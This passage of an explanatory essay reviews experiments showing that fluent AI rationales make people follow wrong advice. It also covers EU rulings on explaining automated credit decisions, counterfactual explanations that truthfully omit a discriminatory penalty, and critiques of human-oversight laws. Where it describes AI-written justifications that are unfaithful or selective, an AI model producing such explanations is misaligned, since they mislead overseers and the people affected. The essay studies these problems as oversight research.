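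*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is the largest of the medical trials and tested laypeople and primary care doctors separately. According to the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), 623 laypeople each judged whether the spots in twelve photographs were melanomas, a type of skin cancer, or ordinary moles. The AI was right about ten of the twelve. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar pictures, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The paragraph was a written rationale in the sense of the first section, because a separate classifier had made the prediction and GPT-4V only wrote a justification for it.

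When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised laypeople's accuracy by 8.6 points, and the prediction with a paragraph of explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points without the paragraph and 21.1 with it. In both cases, the effects of heat maps and similar pictures fell between these two. In one example, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the paragraph described the mole's two halves as mismatched. The description was fair, and such a mismatch is a textbook sign of melanoma, so a layperson had little reason to doubt it.

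Participants who read the paragraphs still improved most overall, by 7.7 points against 4.8 for those shown only the prediction, because the AI was right so often. If the effect sizes stayed the same, they would lose this advantage with an AI that was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to safety here, because most of the improvement across the formats came from ordinary moles, and the AI did much less to help people recognise cancer.

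The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when reasons were added to the AI's recommendation. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, good advice came from the standard model and bad advice from the biased one. In the other two trials, good advice means correct recommendations and bad advice means incorrect ones.

| Trial | Participants | Standard for "correct" | Good advice | Bad advice |
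|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues (heat maps) | 457 clinicians | Specialists' review of records | +1.5 | About +2, not significant |
| Khanna and colleagues (text) | 257 medical students | Exam answer key | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Xu and colleagues (text) | 623 laypeople | Known diagnosis of each spot | +4.8 | −6.5 |

Doctors appeared to resist the paragraphs. In a harder task, 153 primary care doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses for each picture, and two of the researchers with medical training marked the answers. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the doctors' accuracy improved by 25.8 points when they saw only the prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw a paragraph, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paragraphs did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy.

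Xu and colleagues attribute this resistance to expertise, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The doctors' first, unaided diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. They also did a different task from the laypeople, as the researchers acknowledge. To study experience separately, the researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students.

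### How far a sensible person should follow the advice

It is tempting to treat every student who gave up a right answer as gullible. Khanna and colleagues' mathematical model shows why this would be unfair. They start from Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. If a student gives probability p to a drug and the AI then recommends it, the new probability is

p·μ·w / [p·μ·w + (1 − p)·(1 − μ)/4]

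In the model, μ is the AI's accuracy, 0.73, and the AI's errors are assumed to fall evenly on the four other drugs. The weight w is how much more convincing the reasons make the recommendation seem, and it equals 1 if no reasons are given.

Suppose a student gives 40 per cent to the right drug and 20 per cent to the drug that the AI wrongly recommends. With w = 1, her probability for the recommended drug should rise to 73 per cent, and that for the right one should fall to 13.5 per cent. Her reasoning is sound, because she knows only that the AI is usually right, not that it is wrong in this case. If the AI's reasons double the weight, the recommended drug rises to 84 per cent and the right one falls to 8 per cent.

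Reasons would help her if they seemed weaker when the advice was wrong, so that w then fell below 1. The model assumes that they do not, on the grounds that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. The results fit this assumption but do not prove it. They also suggest that much of the excess trust came from the recommendation itself. When the AI was right, students changed their answers as if it were 88 per cent accurate with reasons and 84 per cent accurate without them.

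Khanna and colleagues also argue that reasons made the students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their evidence is that reasons increased how far students moved from their first answers, and did so more when the advice was wrong. However, students who already agreed with right advice had little room to move, so this may not reflect any loss of ability. If we read the average points as rates of accepting right advice and correcting wrong advice, d′, the measure of discrimination from the first section, rises from about 0.1 without reasons to 0.2 with them. These figures are crude, since a student could reject a wrong drug and choose another wrong one. But they suggest that students could barely tell good advice from bad in either condition, and that reasons mainly made them more willing to accept advice, whether good or bad.

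### Screening ideas that have no answer key

No one can immediately check whether grant screeners chose well, because a health project may take years to succeed or fail. Researchers ran a field experiment in the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge held by MIT Solve, a platform that runs funding competitions for social ventures. 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 submissions met the standard for the next round. The experts were people affiliated with MIT Solve, such as employees, sponsors and reviewers. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a submission, or the recommendation with its reasons.

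*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, first circulated in 2024) mainly reports what the screeners did. With AI, they were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission. Reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective criteria, which concern facts a screener can look up. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts and community screeners responded similarly.

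None of this shows whether the screeners decided better. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the working paper, nevertheless called screeners with AI more discerning, apparently because they rejected more. In signal detection terms, the working paper found a change in the screeners' threshold, which the summary presented as better discrimination between good and bad submissions.

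Later versions of the paper covered the quality of screeners' decisions, and "oversight paradox" replaced "advantage" in the title. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions. They found that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding reasons made screeners follow the recommendations more often without further improving their decisions. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the newest version, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Screeners who read reasons were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, and so turned down more submissions that an expert panel wanted to advance.

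Each version reports that reasons did not improve decisions, but the versions differ on whether screeners who read reasons did better than screeners without AI. Reasons may also have had little average effect on how often screeners followed the AI. The consultancy Okoone, in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, puts agreement with GPT-4 at roughly 75 per cent with or without reasons, against 54 per cent for screeners working alone. If so, the reasons did harm by changing which recommendations screeners followed rather than how many.

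A decision counted as "correct" here if it matched the judgment of a panel, which had four members according to Okoone. A screener who saw promise in an unconventional idea that the panel had underrated would therefore count as wrong. All the errors come from the same 48 submissions, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect. For these reasons, the experiment is better evidence that reasons changed people's decisions than that the changes were mistakes. Still, the direction of the change matters in screening, because a rejected idea may never get a second look. April's manager faces the same asymmetry, since a fluent case for leaving April off the list would end her application.

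### Plain and persuasive wording

If fluent reasons sway people, more persuasive ones might sway them more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, with 320 people from an online panel and preregistered hypotheses. Each participant made 20 predictions, either about whether a person earned more than a certain income or about whether a pupil passed a course. For each one, they saw a short table of facts, such as age, education or study time, and GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else, while the others also read an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers checked the participants' predictions against the records in the original datasets.

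Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. Reliance on the AI also didn't rise with persuasiveness as they had expected. Neutral explanations increased reliance compared with the bare prediction, but persuasive ones had a less certain effect, and extreme ones, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, had no clear effect. A company therefore can't prevent overreliance just by telling its language model to write in a plain style.

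In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which may explain why accuracy stayed level even though people relied more on an AI that was right about 70 per cent of the time. The experiment had only 40 people in each combination of dataset and explanation, so it could have missed a small change in accuracy. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. Few overseers get this feedback, and it might have taught participants when to doubt the AI, but explanations still did not make them more accurate.

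### People with AI compared with AI alone

These results fit the broader pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better in that experiment, the people alone or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required people to make a decision rather than create something. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

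Both the medical students and the laypeople in the skin study would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's advice. GPT-4o alone was right 73 per cent of the time, while the students who received its advice averaged between 68 and 72 per cent, depending on the format. The laypeople scored 75.8 per cent with an AI that was right in 83.3 per cent of their cases.

Reasons that make people more likely to follow the AI can therefore raise average accuracy while weakening oversight, as the persuasive rationale did in the first section's table. A hospital that wanted only high average accuracy could use the AI without a doctor. It keeps a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes, and written reasons made the students and the laypeople perform worse when the AI was wrong.

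The meta-analysis also found that in experiments where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, perhaps because these people were better at judging when to follow the AI. But its experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few could have used the kind of fluent rationale that GPT-4 writes.

### When checking is easier than redoing the task

Some explanations do help people catch errors, and the best-supported account of when they do concerns the cost of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. Put simply, it pays to check if

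chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the error > effort of checking

Five experiments with 731 people, mostly using mazes, tested the idea. An AI suggested an exit, and in some conditions an explanation traced the route to it. Following a marked route through a large maze takes much less effort than solving the maze, and people can spot a false route where it crosses a wall. The explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard but made no clear difference when they were easy, since people could then find the exit almost as quickly as they could check the route. Larger rewards for accuracy also reduced overreliance.

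An explanation doesn't help people check an AI's answer if studying it takes as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage for a reading comprehension task and explained its summary. Studying the summary and explanation was as hard as doing the exercise, and people accepted the AI's answer.

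*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, argues that an explanation helps people do better than either they or the AI would alone only if it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations cannot do this, however clear they are. For example, a route through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, but a list of a pupil's study habits does not prove that the pupil passed.

The income and pupil predictions support this. Participants could compare every explanation with the table of facts, but they could not learn from even an accurate explanation how a particular pupil had done. The MIT Solve experiment is a more interesting test because screeners could check objective claims, but not subjective ones, against the submission. Reasons increased compliance only for the subjective ones. Screeners who clicked more while considering an objective reason for rejection were also more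 likely to overrule it, particularly when GPT-4 had given its reasons. The clicks are weaker evidence, since screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view.

In the skin studies, the difficulty of checking an explanation also depended on the reader. Laypeople could see at a glance that the two halves of a mole did not match, but they could not check the diagnosis because they did not know how often harmless moles look like that. Dermatologists can check both the observation and the diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 per cent with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7 per cent with explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless lesions classified correctly. The benefit was small and uneven, with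 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment are harder to reconcile with the account. Clinicians needed only a moment to see that a highlight was in the wrong place, yet the maps did not significantly reduce the damage from the biased model. Easy checking is evidently not enough if people don't know what a fault looks like. In the inequality above, the effort was low, but so was the chance that checking would reveal the error.

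The students in Khanna and colleagues' study all answered each question before they saw any advice, so they had already done the work that people are said to avoid when they accept an AI's answer. Reasons for wrong advice still drew them away from right answers, so avoiding effort cannot fully explain why people accept wrong advice. The students probably couldn't tell whether the AI's argument was better than their own, because judging an argument for a drug takes much the same knowledge as choosing the drug. This supports Fok and Weld's emphasis on whether people can verify an answer over Vasconcelos and colleagues' emphasis on whether verifying it is worth the effort.

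The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) blames overreliance on mental shortcuts and proposes interfaces that force people to think, for instance by making them decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Xu and colleagues found some support for this. When the AI was wrong, both laypeople and doctors did worse if they saw its prediction first. But Khanna and colleagues' students always answered first and were still misled. Deciding first gives people their own answer to compare with the AI's, but it doesn't show them which answer is better.

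Khanna and colleagues propose showing reasons only when the AI is very confident. They estimate that this would be worth $2.42 billion a year worldwide, compared with $1.82 billion if every recommendation came with reasons, but they extrapolate from exam questions to 500 million medical decisions. The policy would also present the AI's errors most persuasively when it is very confident, and leave doctors without reasons in doubtful cases, when they might want something to check.

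Another approach, which researchers call evaluative AI, is to give people evidence for and against each option. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested it with people reporting illegal online content under the EU's Digital Services Act. They were more accurate and handled the AI's errors better than with conventional explanations. But the median decision took 236 seconds instead of 204, and the reasons people wrote in their reports were no better.

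## Credit refusals and the legal right to an explanation

Doctors and grant screeners see an AI's reasons because they have a decision to make. People who are refused credit have no part in the decision, but in the European Union they have a legal right to an explanation of it. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). It began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract.

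### A good score and a refusal

The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's ability to pay. The customer, whom the judgment calls CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company sued, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the company, finding that she could not understand from this how it had arrived at her score.

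Dun & Bradstreet then told CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had done enough. CK went to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company had to disclose to her. The expert listed the data about her that went into the score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the company should give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

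The information CK received showed that she had very good credit, yet she was refused because she had been assessed as unable to pay even €10 a month. The explanation was apparently unfaithful, and CK could tell only because it contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a plausible reason for a low score, she would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Who owes the explanation

Dun & Bradstreet could owe CK an explanation even though it did not itself refuse CK anything. The Court of Justice had dealt with this situation in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores and banks used them to decide on loans. The bank could not explain a score it had only bought, and SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing a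 score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. An agency in that position therefore has to explain the score, but the ruling left open how much it has to explain.

### What the court required

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the court ruled that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to obtain, and it must let the person understand which of their data the system used. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated.

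The court said that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step in the process is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person to use. It reasoned that people need the explanation to exercise their right under Article 22 to give their view of an automated decision and contest it. It suggested that for a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

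Companies can no longer withhold an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment also rules out laws like Austria's, which denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

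The Vienna court had also asked whether the recipient must be able to verify the explanation, since a company could otherwise give false information. The Court of Justice replied that people can check their own data under another part of Article 15, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why its actual assessment of CK differed from the result it gave her. The Court did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, but the recipient can usually judge only whether it is plausible. Data protection authorities are better placed to check whether it is faithful, because Article 58 lets them demand all the information they need from a company.

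### The provisions and their dates

Two more provisions, both in the EU's AI Act, concern oversight and explanations of decisions people make with AI. The table shows all four as they stood in December 2026.

| Provision | Content | Application to credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People can ask for meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences of automated decisions about them | Since May 2018 |
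| GDPR, Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or they explicitly consent | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes interpreting and overriding their outputs | From 2 December 2027 |
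| AI Act, Article 86 | People can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for a clear explanation of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below |

If a company relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

Article 14 would have applied from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it and most other duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply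 by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring system for years without any duty under Article 14.

The amendment did not change Article 86, which fills a gap in the GDPR by also covering decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI's output. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the duty to explain falls on the lender that uses the system, not on the system's maker. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is doubtful whether a credit applicant can rely on Article 86 before then.

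The GDPR provisions may change too. The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 as part of a broader simplification of digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against the change, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that the member states' first draft compromise dropped it. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026. That position would make it simpler for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until its members agree on their position.

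### Later rulings and a fine

In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had sent the SCHUFA case to the Court of Justice, ruled against SCHUFA. The agency had given a consumer a score of 85.96 per cent, and a lender then rejected the consumer's loan application. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court found that SCHUFA had failed to explain which factors and weights produced the score, and that its generic explanations were not enough.

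Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for a similar failure. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) describes how the company's algorithms, without human oversight, rejected credit card applications from people with good credit. When the applicants asked why, they received boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. A regulator can easily see that a standard letter does not explain an individual refusal, but a specific, false explanation would be much harder to catch.

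German courts have disagreed more about whether a score was decisive. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court presumed that a company that pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless the other side proves otherwise. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* recounts that the regional court in Bamberg drew a similar inference from the score's commercial use and from banks' letters. But in OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), Munich's higher regional court would not prohibit scoring unless the claimant identified a decision that rested mainly on the score. That case concerned a ban on scoring rather than an explanation, but applicants seeking explanations would also struggle if they had to prove the score's role, because they don't know how the lender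 used it.

### Two true explanations of one refusal

The court's suggestion that companies explain how different data would have changed the result resembles a proposal in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In that paper, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed telling people about a small change to their data that would have led to a different decision. Unlike LIME, which estimates the effect of small changes whether or not they would alter the outcome, a counterfactual explanation gives a change large enough to reverse it. The company can provide this explanation without revealing its formula.

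To find one, a program searches for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real application x but receives the score y′ needed for approval:

minimise over x′, with λ as large as necessary: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the scoring system. The first term penalises an altered application that misses the required score, and the program raises λ until the miss is negligible. The second term, d, is the distance between the two applications. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in all the details after dividing each by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far a typical applicant is from the median:

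d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 50 on this formula:

score = 20 + 12 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 2 × years at current address − 15 if the address is in a listed district

Dana earns €2,500 a month and has lived for three years in a listed district. Her score is 20 + 30 + 6 − 15 = 41, so the lender refuses her. Each of these changes would have reversed the refusal:

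| Change to Dana's application | Score |
|---|---|
| Income of €3,250 instead of €2,500 | 50 |
| An address outside the listed districts | 56 |

Both explanations are true. If the lender sends her only the first, she will probably conclude that she earns too little. She will not learn that the lender marks down whole districts, or that an income of €2,000 would have been enough without that penalty. Marking down districts may amount to ethnic discrimination if certain groups are concentrated in them.

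A lender can leave the address out of an explanation without intending to hide it. If the median absolute deviation (MAD) for income is €500, a €750 change in income has a distance of 750/500 = 1.5. District is a yes-or-no variable, so if most applicants live outside the listed districts, its MAD is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The analyst then has to choose a distance by hand, and the data don't determine the right one. The search returns the address if the analyst chooses 1, but the income if the analyst chooses 2.

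Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals, which would help Dana. It might not help her neighbour, who has also lived there for three years but earns €1,500 and scores 29. Without the penalty the neighbour would score 44 and still be refused, so no counterfactual can change only the address. An income of €3,250 would again be enough. The lender could truthfully tell the neighbour this without mentioning the district, even though the penalty took 15 points off the score and raised the income needed by €1,250.

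A letter that mentioned only income would probably not meet the Court of Justice's requirements, because Dana could not tell from it that the lender had used her address. Adding "we also considered your address" might fix that, but she still would not know that her address alone was the reason for the refusal.

### What an applicant needs and what a reviewer needs

To contest one refusal, Dana needs to know which data the lender used, whether they were correct, and which of them led to the refusal. Two sentences could be enough to explain this, and the full formula might only confuse her. She can also provide facts the lender doesn't have, for example that she moved out of the listed district last month.

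If Dana contests the refusal, the lender's reviewer has to decide whether to reverse it. The formula that the court thought unsuitable for applicants may be the best explanation available to the reviewer, since it is short enough to recalculate by hand and shows the penalty at once. Someone overseeing the whole system needs more. One sensible step would be to rescore everyone the lender refused, without the penalty, and count how many would have passed. If 130 out of 1,000 did, that would show that 13% of the refusals depended on the penalty, which no collection of individually chosen counterfactuals could show reliably. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for fairness, and may not be enough where people have to understand how the system works.

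Complaints also give an overseer a skewed sample of errors. People who receive loans they cannot repay seldom ask why the lender approved them, so a right to an explanation mostly reveals wrongful refusals. Those are hard to prove, because the lender eventually finds out which approved borrowers default, but nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have paid. CK may well have been able to afford €10 a month, but the operator refused her, so nobody found out.

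### Whether oversight laws protect bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green objects to relying on people to check algorithms. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and do not become reliably better at telling the two apart when given an explanation. Green argues that requiring oversight also makes matters worse by legitimising the system. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who supervises it, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

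Green also argues that laws aimed at "solely" automated decisions, such as Article 22, give organisations a reason to add a person who approves whatever the system recommends. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 this way, because a score that a lender follows closely can itself count as the automated decision. But a lender can still have a clerk look briefly at the score and then claim that the clerk decided.

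The evidence from doctors and medical students in the previous section mostly supports Green's first claim, but it does not show that oversight has to fail. People rejected more of the AI's wrong suggestions when an explanation made the suggestions easy to check, as in the mazes. Lawmakers could also require more than the presence of a person, using Sterz and colleagues' requirements of causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Under Article 14, overseers should already be aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Defenders of oversight can add that without a human reviewer, an applicant like CK would have nobody to hear her side.

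This last point justifies a right of appeal, but an appeal is not evidence that the system is safe. Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that the planned oversight works, and that the public then has a say before the system goes into use. He and the defenders therefore disagree mainly about who has to prove what. Article 14 does not require a maker to show that overseers catch any particular share of wrong decisions, so a company could formally comply with an oversight arrangement that nobody has tested. Green has the better argument on this point. His proposal concerns public agencies, and for private lenders a regulator would have to take the public's place.

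### Lenders who preferred not to look

An overseer who can use an explanation may still choose not to read it. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied this in experiments described in *Explanations on Mute*, from the school's AI Institute. Participants acting as loan officers allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 to one of two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80 per cent of participants chose to see these classifications, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when offered one.

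Some participants earned a larger bonus if the borrower repaid. They were more likely than others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race and gender. In one condition that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference almost disappeared. This comparison is stronger evidence of deliberate avoidance than the 45 per cent figure, since people may skip an explanation because they expect it to be dull. The participants were playing the role of loan officers, but a real lender's staff have the same financial reason not to find out that a profitable score depends on race.

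These participants lacked fitting intentions more than epistemic access. A lender could show the explanation by default, or pay reviewers in a way that does not depend on repayment. The right in Article 15 has an advantage here because it gives the explanation to the person with the strongest motive to find a mistake.

In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict over fairness and still found that people undervalued explanations. Participants assessed a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had a two-year employment gap, and stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They were then told, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because the label was probably wrong if the gap had caused it, but the certificate was no reason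 to dismiss the label if something else had. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when Chan took them through the reasoning step by step, in which case it increased by 23.7 per cent.

A borrower knows about documents like the certificate, but a lender usually does not. If she learns that the gap lowered her score, she can send in the certificate, but this helps her only if the reviewer sees that it undermines the score.

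## Reviewing officials by their stated reasons: administrative law

Someone who contests a credit refusal has to rely on the lender's account of it. American judges face a similar limit when they review decisions by government officials. They cannot see into an official's mind, and they often lack the expertise to remake the decision. Under administrative law, which governs what public agencies do, judges work from a written record and a statement of reasons instead. This is the strongest precedent for overseeing decisions indirectly, and its main principles come from two disputes, one over the fees for selling cattle in Kansas City and one over shares in a utility company.

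### The Secretary and the 11,000 pages

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture cut the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The law allowed this only after a "full hearing". The agents sued, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments and knew the case only from talking to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that an order made this way would be void, because "the one who decides must hear."

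Hughes allowed an examiner to take the evidence in the Secretary's place and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then weighed the evidence that justified his decision. But the Secretary's word was not enough to prove that he had done so. His order mentioned "careful consideration of the entire record", and Hughes replied that if courts had to accept such statements, officials could escape the law's conditions by mere assertion.

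The Secretary then had to testify. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics. He had read parts of it to get the general sense, read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and discussed 180 proposed findings with the officials responsible for them. He signed the findings after changing a few rates. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, but it still struck down his order because the findings came from the same bureau that had argued the government's case against the agents, and the agents first saw them when the order arrived, too late to answer them. When the Court refused to rehear the case a month later, it added the stricter reason that the Secretary had not based the findings on his own consideration of the evidence.

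A decision-maker could therefore use a summary of 11,000 pages, but could not adopt one side's version of the case if the other side had no chance to challenge it. A hiring manager who reads only the system's rationale for April's rank is worse off than the Secretary, who had at least read the agents' briefs.

The Secretary later issued an order setting fees for 1933 to 1937 at the same level as before. The lower court had been holding the disputed part of the agents' fees since 1933, and the government asked it to distribute the money according to the new order. The agents objected, and their lawyers questioned the Secretary in court about how thoroughly he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that the lower court should never have allowed this questioning. He reasoned that questioning a judge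 this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that an official with similar duties deserved the same respect. He wrote that courts should assume such officials have "conscience and intellectual discipline", and he found nothing in the record to suggest otherwise.

Justice Roberts disagreed. The agents had shown that their costs had risen since 1933, yet according to Roberts the new order repeated nearly every cost finding from the old one to the fourth decimal place. The Secretary had also left out his department's own data on two firms that had worked under his rates. The majority read the same record and concluded that the Secretary had weighed the changes. A record helps outsiders judge whether an official considered something, but it does not always settle the question.

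### Judged on the reasons given at the time

The second dispute concerned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. While the SEC was considering plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The SEC found no fraud, but it made the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest. It said that earlier court rulings barred people in positions of trust from making such purchases.

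In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court's majority found that the earlier court rulings on which the SEC had based its order did not forbid managers from buying their company's stock during a reorganisation. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule, because managers control their timing. The majority thought the SEC might well have the power to make such a rule, but refused to uphold the order on this ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it decided. Under what lawyers call the *Chenery* rule, courts have since judged agencies on the reasons they gave at the time.

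The Chenery rule is unusually strict because it lets courts uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that American courts uphold statutes and lower-court judgments for reasons that Congress or the lower court never gave. Frankfurter explained in the Chenery opinion that Congress had entrusted certain judgments to the agency alone. A court that supplied a better reason would be making the agency's decision for it.

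Justice Black objected that the Court was only requiring the SEC to "use more words". He was largely right. According to the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the SEC "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the justices upheld the order. The rule evidently cannot guarantee that an agency's stated reason is its real one. But it does stop the agency's lawyers from replacing a reason once someone has refuted it, so officials have to commit to reasons that others can attack.

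### What makes an official's reasons worth reading

Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to decide disability claims. The model refuses a warehouse worker's claim, explaining that her doctor reported she can sit for six hours a day.

She and a judge can open the file and see whether the report says that. This check also works well for AI, since a computer can log every document the model received. But a true statement about the report does not show that the report decided her claim, since her age might have decided it instead.

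She can also object if the agency tells her the reason in time. The stockyard agents did this very effectively, but they had lawyers and over half a million dollars at stake, and they took the case to the Supreme Court four times over eleven years. Few people who lose a disability claim could do the same, just as few rejected borrowers will make full use of a right to an explanation.

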